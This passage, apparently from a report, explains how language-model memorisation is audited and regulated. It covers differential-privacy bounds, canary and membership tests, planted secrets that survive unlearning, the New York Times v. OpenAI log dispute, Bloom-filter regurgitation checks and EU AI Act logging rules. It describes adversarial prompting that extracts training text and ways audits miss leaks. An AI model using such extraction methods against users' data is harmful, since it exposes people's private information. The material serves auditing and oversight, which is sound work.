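Here M is the training procedure and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and if both ε and δ are zero, the record makes no difference. In practice, developers cap the effect of each example on the weights at every training step and then add random noise.

The guarantee also limits membership inference, because the share of members that a test detects cannot exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is about 2.7% at ε = 1 and about 55% at ε = 4. The second limit is higher than the 49.6% that Panda and colleagues achieved on a model with no such protection. A company's claim that it used differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε.

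The mathematics gives an upper limit on leakage, and an audit with canaries gives a lower limit. Panda and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model with ε = 4 and showed from its behaviour that the true ε was at least about 1. If an audit's lower limit exceeds the ε that a company claims, the company has made a mistake. This audit could not have caught such a mistake, because even if all 100 of its guesses had been right, it could have shown only that ε was at least 2.99 (at 99% confidence), which is below 4.

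Differential privacy also makes models worse. In the same study, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 16.1 to 22.5. The guarantee also covers only one record, so someone whose details appear on many web pages gets less protection than the stated ε suggests.

### Leaks that an audit can miss

The EDPB accepts a passed test only as evidence that the model resists that particular attack. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (August 2026), Che, Xu and Yuan report results that support this caution. They planted secrets in several ways in small language models, mainly Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, then ran the audits that practitioners use, and no single audit caught every leak.

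In one experiment, someone who knew where to look could recover at least 98% of the secrets, but prompting the model with the opening of the document that contained the secret recovered none. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of five common membership tests detected between 8% and 23% at a false-positive rate of 5%. A more compute-intensive test, which trains comparison models, detected all of these secrets but did no better than chance on a different leak.

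Conversely, a membership test perfectly separated 16 secrets from unseen text, but the researchers recovered only one of them with 16 guesses at each.

Che and colleagues also tested deletion, which the GDPR entitles people to request in some circumstances. They ran a standard procedure for making a model forget a text, continuing until the model passed the usual check. They could still recover the same secret by another route in 81% to 100% of attempts.

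Someone who controls the training has to create most of these leaks deliberately, so the results are not evidence that ordinary models contain many of them. The results matter when a regulator relies on tests run by a company that wants to pass.

The researchers also calculated how hard a secret must be to guess before extracting it counts as evidence. For a model trained with ε = 4, a canary is informative only if the best single guess at it has less than about a 1 in 545 chance of being right. Guessing alone reproduced 32.1% of the canaries that were easier to guess than this, but it failed in all 39 cases that were harder. Much personal data is easy to guess by this standard, including a person's sex, year of birth or a common illness. Che and colleagues recommend membership tests over extraction for such facts.

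### Health records

Hospitals increasingly use models trained on patients' records instead of prose. These records are sequences of coded diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, usually with names removed, so tests built for sentences do not fit them well. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that need no access to the model's weights. Some examine the records a model generates, and others examine its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a patient's history.

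The tests aim to separate harmful memorisation from ordinary medical knowledge. A model that predicts insulin for a diabetic patient has learned a general pattern. If the model also predicts a rare condition found in only one patient's file, it may be disclosing that patient's history. The researchers tried the tests on one publicly available model, paid particular attention to vulnerable groups of patients, and released the software.

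According to MIT News, the tests also address how much an attacker already needs to know. The EDPB's assessment includes a similar factor, the additional information needed to identify someone. A leak that requires most of a patient's file as a prompt threatens fewer people than one that requires only an age and a postcode. The first kind may still matter if the attacker is an insurer or a relative who has most of the file and wants the rest.

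### The objection that models are not databases

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research group, rejects the idea that models store personal data. Its 2026 issue brief, *LLMs Are Not Databases*, argues that weights encode probabilities and contain no records that anyone could look up. According to the brief, word-for-word copying is rare and mostly affects repetitive or highly predictable text, and private individuals are at little risk unless their details recur across the web. ICLE concludes that the law should regulate what a model discloses, because rules based on what it supposedly contains would burden useful technology with little gain in privacy.

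ICLE is right that copying is uncommon in most tests, but one of its main figures is misleading. It says that Carlini and colleagues confirmed 604 copies among more than 600,000 GPT-2 outputs, a rate of about 0.1%. The researchers checked only the 1,800 most suspicious outputs, and about a third of those were copies. The overall rate is far below a third, but it is 0.1% only if none of the unchecked outputs were copies.

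The EDPB agrees that models usually contain no separate records, but says that information can relate to a person however a machine encodes it. Its test is whether someone can extract that information by reasonable means. The rarity of leaks alone does not prove that a model is anonymous, because the test protects each person, not just the average one. But the EDPB does not presume that every model contains personal data, and if a provider can show that leaks from its model are as unlikely as ICLE believes, the model is anonymous.

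ICLE bases its legal argument on US federal and Californian law, which mostly imposes duties on particular businesses and on disclosure. The argument does not apply to the GDPR, which defines personal data to include information that nobody has yet disclosed.

The two sides also disagree about invented facts. If a chatbot says that John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago, it may have combined a common name, a common profession and a large city. ICLE argues that such an answer is not evidence of leaked data. The EDPB counts inaccurate information inferred about a real person as personal data. ICLE's argument is stronger for testing, because a tester cannot show that a plausible personal detail came from the training data without comparing the two. But a false statement about a real person can still harm them, and the GDPR still applies when the information is wrong.

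### When the analysis goes out of date

A finding that a model is anonymous can become outdated as attacks improve. CNIL tells providers to recheck their analysis regularly and recommends giving users a way to report leaks. If a model leaks personal data, the provider must consider whether this is a data breach. It must report a breach to CNIL within 72 hours if people are at risk. A provider that tested properly and could not have foreseen the new attack may escape liability if it reacts correctly. In serious cases, CNIL can still require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

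The legal test may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that information would not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. Under the EDPB's test, what any other person could do also matters. Under the proposed wording, a business that only uses a chatbot could argue that the model holds no personal data as far as that business is concerned. The developer would find this much harder to argue because it has the training data.

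The criteria can also change without new legislation, because the EDPB tells authorities to apply the most recent European guidance on anonymisation. When the EDPB adopted the Opinion, that guidance dated from 2014, and it was already planning new guidelines. An anonymity analysis therefore needs to include the version of the law and guidance used and the attacks tried.

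## ChatGPT's conversation logs in the New York Times lawsuit

Only a company's own conversation logs can show how often its chatbot copies text for ordinary users. OpenAI and a group of publishers have fought over ChatGPT's logs for more than two years in the lawsuit that the *New York Times* filed in December 2023. The other publishers are the Daily News group of newspapers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept.

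American courts make each side hand over relevant evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery in this case. District Judge Sidney Stein hears objections to her orders and will rule on the main legal questions.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

The *Times* asked OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs in January 2024. A year later the publishers complained that OpenAI was still deleting many of them. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those from conversations that users had chosen to erase.

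OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing, and that keeping everything was disproportionate to the needs of the case. The first argument holds only if the deleted conversations resemble the others. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 16 May quoted a hypothetical she had put to the company in January, in which a user finds a way to read *Times* articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the conversations. If many people did this, the surviving logs would show less copying than had occurred. Wang left the order in place but encouraged both sides to look for a way to test whether the logs marked for deletion differed from the rest.

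The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve conversation logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving conversations from accounts linked to several dozen web domains that the publishers had listed, many with names like those of small news sites.

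### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

Nobody could review tens of billions of conversations, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI was to de-identify these first by removing or masking names, contact details and other private information.

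OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and offered instead to search it for conversations involving the publishers' work and hand over only those. Wang rejected this in November 2025, and Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that even conversations without the publishers' text could be relevant to fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, depending partly on whether it harms the market for the original. OpenAI's later filings support Wang on this point, because the company now relies on the rate of copying across all 20 million conversations, which the publishers could not have checked from the matches alone.

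Wang thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a court order restricting what the publishers could do with the data. Stein added that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government had tapped, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. OpenAI had drawn the wiretapping comparison from an earlier case.

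OpenAI delivered a first version of the logs on 15 December 2025. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, or about 950 per conversation. At a hearing a month later, Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs. They predate the company's filter for blocking copied books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later logs show what reached users, but not how much the filter blocked.

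### How a Bloom filter spots copied text

OpenAI (2026) describes the filter in its brief in a parallel lawsuit by book authors. The filter checks each answer as the model writes it. Comparing every answer with trillions of words of training text would take too long, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to record which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves.

The filter begins as a long row of bits, all set to 0, and works as follows.

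1. A program cuts the text to be protected into short overlapping sequences of, say, ten words.
2. Several formulas called hash functions turn each sequence into positions in the row. The positions look random, but the same words always give the same ones. The program changes the bits there to 1.
3. When the model writes ten words, the program applies the same formulas to them and looks up those positions.
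4. If any of the bits is 0, the sequence is certainly not in the set. If all of them are 1, it probably is.

The second answer is uncertain because other sequences may have switched on the same bits. For n sequences, m bits and k hash functions, the false-positive rate is roughly

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions, this comes to about 0.8%, and a billion sequences fit into 1.25 gigabytes. These values are illustrative, not OpenAI's settings. A single hit is therefore weak evidence of copying, but a copied passage of 30 words contains 21 overlapping ten-word sequences, and 21 false hits in a row are extremely unlikely.

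This kind of filter misses a lot of copied text. One changed word alters up to ten of the overlapping sequences, so light rewording can hide a copy. The filter also recognises only the sequences loaded into it. OpenAI loaded those that its internal tests had shown to be especially prone to regurgitation, which are a small part of the training data. The row of bits contains no text, so a hit does not identify the source article, and an investigator needs a second search to find it.

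The filter is OpenAI's last safeguard. The company also removes duplicates from its training data, uses training methods that discourage memorisation, and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text.

A company can run the same check on stored conversations as well as live answers and count the hits, which is why the publishers were so interested in what OpenAI had built.

### What the publishers allege

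On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. Their joint motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) relies heavily on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf. The public copy blacks out most of what Monaco said, so outsiders mostly can't check the publishers' description of it.

The publishers allege that OpenAI started an internal programme called Project Giraffe in May 2022, six months before it launched ChatGPT, and that the programme produced a filter against regurgitation. They say OpenAI also built tools that could search its training data for the publishers' articles, strip personal details from conversations, and detect copied text in those conversations and record the results. According to the publishers, OpenAI had assembled a de-identified collection of 78 million conversations by June 2023,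 and a second collection held 10 million. The total, 88 million, matches the number in Wang's March order.

The publishers contrasted this with what OpenAI had told the court. In September 2024 its lawyers said it had no tools to search the training data efficiently. In May 2025 Monaco declared under oath that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content and would have to design one. The lead lawyer for the *Times* told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026), "OpenAI lied to the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs, the public and the court."

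OpenAI's statements can be read charitably, because filtering a prepared collection of 78 million conversations is much easier than searching tens of billions of compressed records. Early in 2026, OpenAI was still telling the court that it could not search all its outputs for any training data. But OpenAI keeps recent logs searchable for about 30 days before deleting or compressing them, and the publishers can fairly reply that they asked it early in the case to check each month's logs during that time. OpenAI answered that it lacked the technology. If its tools could already do this for 78 million conversations, that answer was at best misleading.

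The publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence. They say it compressed tens of billions of conversations on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. They say it also deleted nearly all its API logs, along with billions of ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or had held with history switched off. Some of these deletions allegedly continued after the May 2025 order.

These deletions also affected the sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI replaced about 5% of the chosen conversations because it no longer had them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together, the replacements make up nearly 9% of the sample, which the publishers round up to 10%. The publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. They also say the version of 22 January still masks their web domains and many names,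 including their own, which makes their articles harder to find.

### OpenAI's answers and what the judge has found

OpenAI opposed the sanctions motion in mid-August. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", and pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on discovery. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considers its conduct routine for a hard-fought case.

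OpenAI had already said in earlier letters that the 78 million conversations were copies from the same pool as the sample and were neither complete nor representative. In May 2026 it said the publishers had been able to inspect this collection since April 2025. If so, OpenAI did not hide the data completely, but it is hard to see why it then spent months opposing the data's release. The publishers suggest that OpenAI had either buried the files among the training data or forgotten they were there.

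OpenAI also accuses the *Times* of having secretly deleted records of its own use of OpenAI's models.

Wang has ruled on parts of this dispute, and the table separates her findings from the allegations.

| Subject | What the publishers allege | What the judge has found or said |
|---|---|---|
| Monaco's first testimony, January 2026 | OpenAI obstructed it | Found that the objections and answers "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning; ordered a second session |
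| Redactions in the sample | They ruined the first version and still hamper searches | Called the first version "unusable"; no known finding on the second |
| Deletions after 13 May 2025 | OpenAI knowingly disobeyed the order | In February 2026, called compliance "an ongoing issue" |
| Refusal to hand over the full sample | Privacy was a pretext | Remarked that neither likely explanation "bode well for OpenAI" |
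| Ability to search the logs | OpenAI misled the court for two years | No known finding |

Wang ordered the second session because Monaco was badly prepared for the first. She put off deciding on penalties until afterwards, according to a news report on Currier's blog.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million logs at all. They also want it to declare as fact that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, to tell the jury so, and to forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise. Under American procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. Without that intent, the court may do no more than is needed to cure the harm the loss caused.

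The publishers' request to exclude the sample is easier to defend than their request for a finding of "substantial and systematic" copying. A company that damaged a sample should not be able to cite it as representative. But the publishers' experts also found very little copying in the logs, and the finding would have to rest mainly on conversations that nobody can now read.

On 4 September, the publishers held back their claims about ChatGPT's outputs because the motion was still undecided, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

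### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

On the same day, OpenAI asked Stein to decide the case without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of word-for-word regurgitation. It also gives the rates that the publishers' experts calculated.

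| Whose expert | Reported rate | Equivalent per billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1,200 |
| *New York Times* and Daily News | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 200 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 80 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 20 |

For the first row, 24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.0000012, or 0.00012%, which is 1,200 instances per billion conversations. OpenAI has said that it keeps tens of billions of conversations, and at this rate every ten billion would contain about 12,000 instances. With only 24 events, the 95% interval from chance alone is roughly 770 to 1,790 per billion. This interval assumes that the sample was properly random, which the publishers deny.

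The copied passages were short. The longest that the filings identify were 29 and 43 words.

Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. The expert then used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' 19 outlets, and recovered 2.3% of their text on average from more than 9,400 prompts.

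Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis ran more than 250 million prompts, including on unreleased OpenAI models and with settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. According to OpenAI, the experts got some text from fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those.

OpenAI presents these numbers as tiny, and they are for any one article, since 4.4% of an 800-word article is about 35 words. But the *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, and 2.6% of that number would be about 157,000 articles.

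### Why the figures do not contradict each other

The long matches that the *Times* exhibited with its complaint and the rate of 0.00012% can both be accurate. GPT-4 produced the matches when someone was trying to get an article, whereas the rate comes from logs of all kinds of requests, including those for recipes and computer code.

The rate is low partly because the denominator includes every conversation, and most have nothing to do with a newspaper. If users wanted the text of a news article in one conversation in a thousand, the sample would contain 20,000 such conversations, and 24 copies among them would be a rate of 0.12%, a thousand times the rate for the whole sample. The true share is not public. The articles' age also lowers the rate. More than 95% of the *Times* articles in the case appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two thirds before 1981, so few people are likely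 to ask for them.

The lowest rate that Barmina and colleagues measured for everyday sentences, 0.4%, is more than 3,000 times OpenAI's rate. But their models had none of ChatGPT's safeguards, and they counted text from anywhere in the training data, while OpenAI's expert counted only text from the publishers' articles.

### What can move the rate

The rates in the table above probably do not all use the same denominator. The Intercept's rate, applied to 20 million conversations, would give 0.4 of a conversation, so its expert must have used a larger collection or a different unit. The unit matters because the sample's 20 million conversations contain 95 million answers. Dividing the same 24 copies by the number of answers would cut the rate to about 0.000025%.

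The number of matches also depends on how a match is defined. The 43-word passage would meet the usual fifty-token minimum but the 29-word one would not, and neither would meet the 100-word minimum from the study of whole books. Counting only word-for-word matches also leaves out close paraphrase, which the publishers complain about as well. For the separate question of which articles OpenAI copied for training, the *Times* and the Daily News group use a looser test, which requires 80% of an article's three-word sequences to appear in OpenAI's copy and one shared run of 16 words.

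De-identification breaks up matches because it removes names, which are common in news stories. If a tool masks a politician's name in the middle of a 43-word quotation, it leaves two runs of about 20 words, and a search for 30 consecutive words misses the quotation.

The date of the conversations determines which models, safeguards and search functions they reflect. ChatGPT could not browse the web until early 2023. After that, a copied passage might come from a page it had just fetched rather than its training data, as in the Delhi case. Conversations with web browsing appear in the 20 million sample but not in the 88 million older logs.

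The public figures don't show more copying in the older logs, which predate the filter. OpenAI counts 68 alleged instances across 108 million conversations, apparently the two collections combined. That is about 0.6 per million, compared with 1.2 per million in the sample. These figures don't establish that the filter had no effect, because the 68 instances come from several experts' reports, and the users, models and functions had changed since the older logs. Measuring the filter's effect would require running the same search on comparable conversations with and without it, or counting what it blocked.

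Even if the roughly 1.7 million conversations that OpenAI replaced had contained copies at ten times the average rate, copying would still have been very rare, with about 43 instances in the original sample instead of 24. That increase would matter to a court calculating damages.

The authors' case shows a similar pattern. OpenAI's expert found 14 instances of text from the authors' 212 books in the 20 million conversations, and all but two were 32 words or shorter. The authors' expert used 5.3 million prompts and got a continuous passage of 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*.

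### Keeping logs and deleting them

The case for keeping logs is that only the operator has the evidence, and OpenAI says it cannot recover the conversations it deleted. An operator that deletes by default may destroy proof of its own conduct without deciding to. In Wang's hypothetical, users who have something to hide may also delete more than others, and no amount of surviving data corrects for that. A regulator would face the same problem when trying to find out, months later, whether a chatbot had given dangerous medical advice.

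Keeping and sharing the logs, however, puts at risk the privacy of users, who are not parties to the lawsuit. People ask ChatGPT for help with their health, work and families, and the order of May 2025 required OpenAI to keep conversations that users had chosen to delete. A stored archive can leak, and other litigants and governments can demand it. De-identification gives limited protection to free text, because someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may be recognisable without a name. OpenAI (2025) told Stein that handing over 20 million conversations was irreconcilable with the rule that discovery must be proportionate.

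The publishers called the privacy argument "a pretext" in a letter to Wang (News Plaintiffs, 2025). They could later point out that OpenAI had already de-identified 78 million conversations for its own purposes. This weakens OpenAI's claims about the burden of the work more than it weakens the privacy objection, because studying users' conversations inside the company is different from giving them to an opponent in court.

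The order for the sample seems easier to defend than the order to keep everything, because it covered a fixed number of masked conversations under strict controls. The preservation order took control away from every user who pressed delete, to guard against what a few of them might have done. A smaller test could have checked Wang's worry. At 1.2 copies per million, a million deleted conversations should contain about one. If the rate among them were ten times higher, they would contain about 12, enough to notice. A sample that size would not reliably reveal a mere doubling, and investigators looking for rare events always have to read a great many innocent conversations. OpenAI later ran a court-ordered search of this kind on some of its logs, but the result is redacted in the public copy of the publishers' motion.

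The publishers' monthly check suggests another compromise. A company could run each month's conversations through a filter, save the number searched, the number of matches, the matching passages, and the model and filter versions, and then delete everything else. A court could then calculate the match rate, and few users would be exposed. But the company would choose what the filter searches for, and after the deletion nobody could check whether the filter had missed anything or search for a work that was not on the list. An independent auditor could reduce the problem by planting known passages among the conversations beforehand and counting how many the filter finds.

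## The European Union's rules on logs and test records

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in almost every sector, sets some record-keeping duties in advance of any dispute. The most detailed apply to high-risk systems, which can seriously affect people's safety, health or fundamental rights. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives recruitment, credit assessment and education as examples. Other duties apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Act has no general duty to log ordinary chatbot conversations, so it would not have settled the dispute in the *New York Times* case, where a judge had to decide which records OpenAI should keep after the lawsuit had begun.

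### What a high-risk system must record

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells a recruiting tool is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

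The Act gives a minimum list of log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. The provider of a recruiting tool must decide for itself which events are relevant, and two careful companies could log quite different events. *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, recommends logging each time the model processes an input, and giving every dataset and training run its own identifier so that someone can later trace how the model was made.

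Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the deployer's. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change the period, and banks follow the record-keeping rules for financial services. Six months may be too short for recruitment, because a rejected applicant may take longer to find out that software was involved, get advice and complain. An employer that deletes its logs after six months would have to explain why that period was appropriate.

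Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the recruiting tool runs on the provider's servers, the employer may see only a score and a recommendation, and only the developer of the underlying model may know which version of the model produced them. The Act requires the provider and its suppliers, including the model's developer, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An auditor should read that agreement early, because another company may hold a missing log.

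Employers can also have logs that they cannot find. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that those policies cover the relevant AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### What the technical documentation contains

As well as logs of what a system did on a particular day, the provider must keep technical documentation of how it designed and tested the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and version, its design and the assumptions behind it, the origin of its training data, its known limits, human oversight measures, and changes made over the system's lifetime.

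The most important item for a red team is the record of testing. The provider must describe its test procedures, data and measures, and include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. That covers much of what an outsider needs to check a finding, though the number of attempts and the cost are not on the list. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, far longer than the minimum for logs of the system's operation. An auditor who arrives after three years may therefore be able to read in full how the provider tested a recruiting tool but find no logs showing how the tool treated any applicant.

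Smaller companies can give the same information on a simpler form that the Commission will design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says this option now extends to companies with fewer than 750 employees, subject to financial limits.

### The new dates

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union amended the Act and postponed them. The wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 stayed the same.

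| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models; documented adversarial testing of the most capable | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Fines on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Logs and technical documentation for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruiting tools | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

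A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. A company could therefore sell a recruiting tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without the logs the rules would otherwise require. But few products built on language models stay unchanged for long, and regulators will probably have to decide whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

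The Commission proposed starting the duties only after it had confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if the standards are late.

### The draft standard on logging

The standard most relevant to Article 12 is *prEN 18229-1*, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) put out for comment on 28 May 2026. Danish Standards listed the consultation as open until 20 August. CEN plans to publish the finished standard on 30 May 2027. The standard relies on another draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), which CEN plans to publish two weeks later, and this would leave providers less than six months before the first deadline. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission has listed it in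 the EU's Official Journal.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. An account is sufficient if an authority or the provider could use it to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A recruiting tool could meet this definition even if its log didn't explain why it rejected anyone, because the version placed on the market can make a bad recommendation while being used for its intended purpose.

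Other parts of the draft are more demanding. The provider has to match the logging to the harm that could result. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify and attribute it, which might take years. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so if a recruiter was supposed to review a recommendation and never did, the log could record that.

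### Why did the assistant reject her?

Suppose that in March 2028 a hospital uses an AI assistant to screen applications for nursing jobs. A software company supplies the assistant, which runs on another company's language model. The assistant recommends rejecting an applicant because she has "no valid registration", and a recruiter confirms the rejection. The applicant is registered, and an auditor asks what went wrong.

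The assistant had tried to look her up in the national register of nurses. The register did not respond in time, the connecting software returned an empty list, and the model treated the empty list as proof that she was not registered. The auditor needs six kinds of record to find this out.

| Record | What it holds in this case | What the auditor cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Whether a recent update changed the assistant's behaviour |
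| Instructions | Everything the supplier and the hospital told the model to do | Whether a rule required rejection when a lookup failed |
| Retrieved documents | Her CV and the hiring policy, as the model received them | Whether the model read an old policy or another person's CV |
| Tool calls | The query to the register, the timeout and the empty reply | Whether she was missing from the register or the register was unavailable |
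| Output | The recommendation and reason, as the model wrote them | Whether other software altered them before the recruiter saw them |
| Human review | The recruiter's name, what was on the screen, the time taken and the decision | Whether anyone checked the recommendation |

The six records also need a shared case number and reliable timestamps, or the auditor will struggle to connect them. Article 12 does not list any of these records for a recruiting tool. A regulator could argue that a deployer cannot monitor the assistant without them, but a provider might reply that a shorter log is enough.

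The reason the assistant gave is weak evidence of why it recommended rejection, because it is just more text from the model. A better method is to rerun the same model version with the saved instructions and documents, first with the lookup's empty reply and then with the correct one. If the assistant recommends rejection in 96 of 100 runs with the empty reply and in 3 of 100 with the correct one, the failed lookup almost certainly caused the rejection. This method works only while the old model version is available.

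Records of human review are easily neglected. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and IAPP's article warns that an organisational chart does not prove that they did. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what should prompt an intervention, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for compliance in high-risk work that people and AI share. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that existed only on paper. In the hospital's case, a perfect technical log would show the timeout but not whether the recruiter had been told to check the register. If the recruiter confirmed 60 rejections in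 four minutes, that would be strong evidence that little checking took place.

### Testing whether the log is good enough

The Act does not prescribe a test of whether people can answer such questions from a log, but a red team can run one by staging failures and asking others to explain them from the log.

1. The red team sets up the assistant with invented applicants and the same logging as the live system.
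2. It stages a different fault in each of several cases, such as a register timeout, an outdated hiring policy, two swapped CVs, a changed instruction, an unannounced model update, or a recruiter who approves without opening the file. It leaves some cases alone.
3. It writes down what it did and gives the account to someone outside both teams.
4. A second team receives only the log. For each case, it states what happened, what caused it and which entries support that conclusion, or answers that the log does not show the cause.
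5. The person holding the account compares it with the answers.

The untouched cases are controls, like those in a memorisation test, because a team that knows every case contains a fault will find one in each. The team also needs to carry out the fourth step without talking to the engineers, who can often explain a failure from memory but may have left the company by the time a regulator asks.

A wrong answer from the second team is more worrying than an admitted gap. If the team cannot tell whether the register responded, the provider knows which log entry to add. But if the team confidently and wrongly concludes that the applicant was unregistered, the log is misleading, and a real investigation would probably make the same mistake.

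A small exercise gives only a rough measure. If the second team explains 18 of 20 cases correctly, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The exercise also covers only the faults the red team thought of. The red team can make it harder by deleting a few log entries to see whether anyone notices. Repeating the exercise with logs that have been stored for five months would show whether the company can still retrieve and read them.

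If a provider runs this test before selling the system, the signed report belongs in its technical documentation. A provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes (Council of the EU, 2024).

### Records for general-purpose models

Separate rules already apply to the language model inside the hospital's assistant. Under Article 53, the developer's basic duty is to draw up technical documentation for the model and keep it up to date, according to Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act*. The required contents, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, include the model's design, its release date, the computing power used to train it, and the type, origin and selection of its training data. The developer gives this documentation to the authorities on request and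 a separate set of information to companies that build on the model. The public gets only a summary of the training content, which does not have to list individual works.

Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these developers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. Annex XI requires their technical documentation to include the evaluation results and a detailed description of any red teaming, whether by the company or by outsiders.

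This makes red-team records a legal requirement, but a looser one than for high-risk systems. Annex XI does not require test logs or signed and dated reports. Developers must also test for systemic risks, such as serious threats to public health or security, and a developer could reasonably decide that reciting a novel is not one. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential, so a publisher or songwriter cannot use these records to find out what a model has memorised.

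### What the Code of Practice adds

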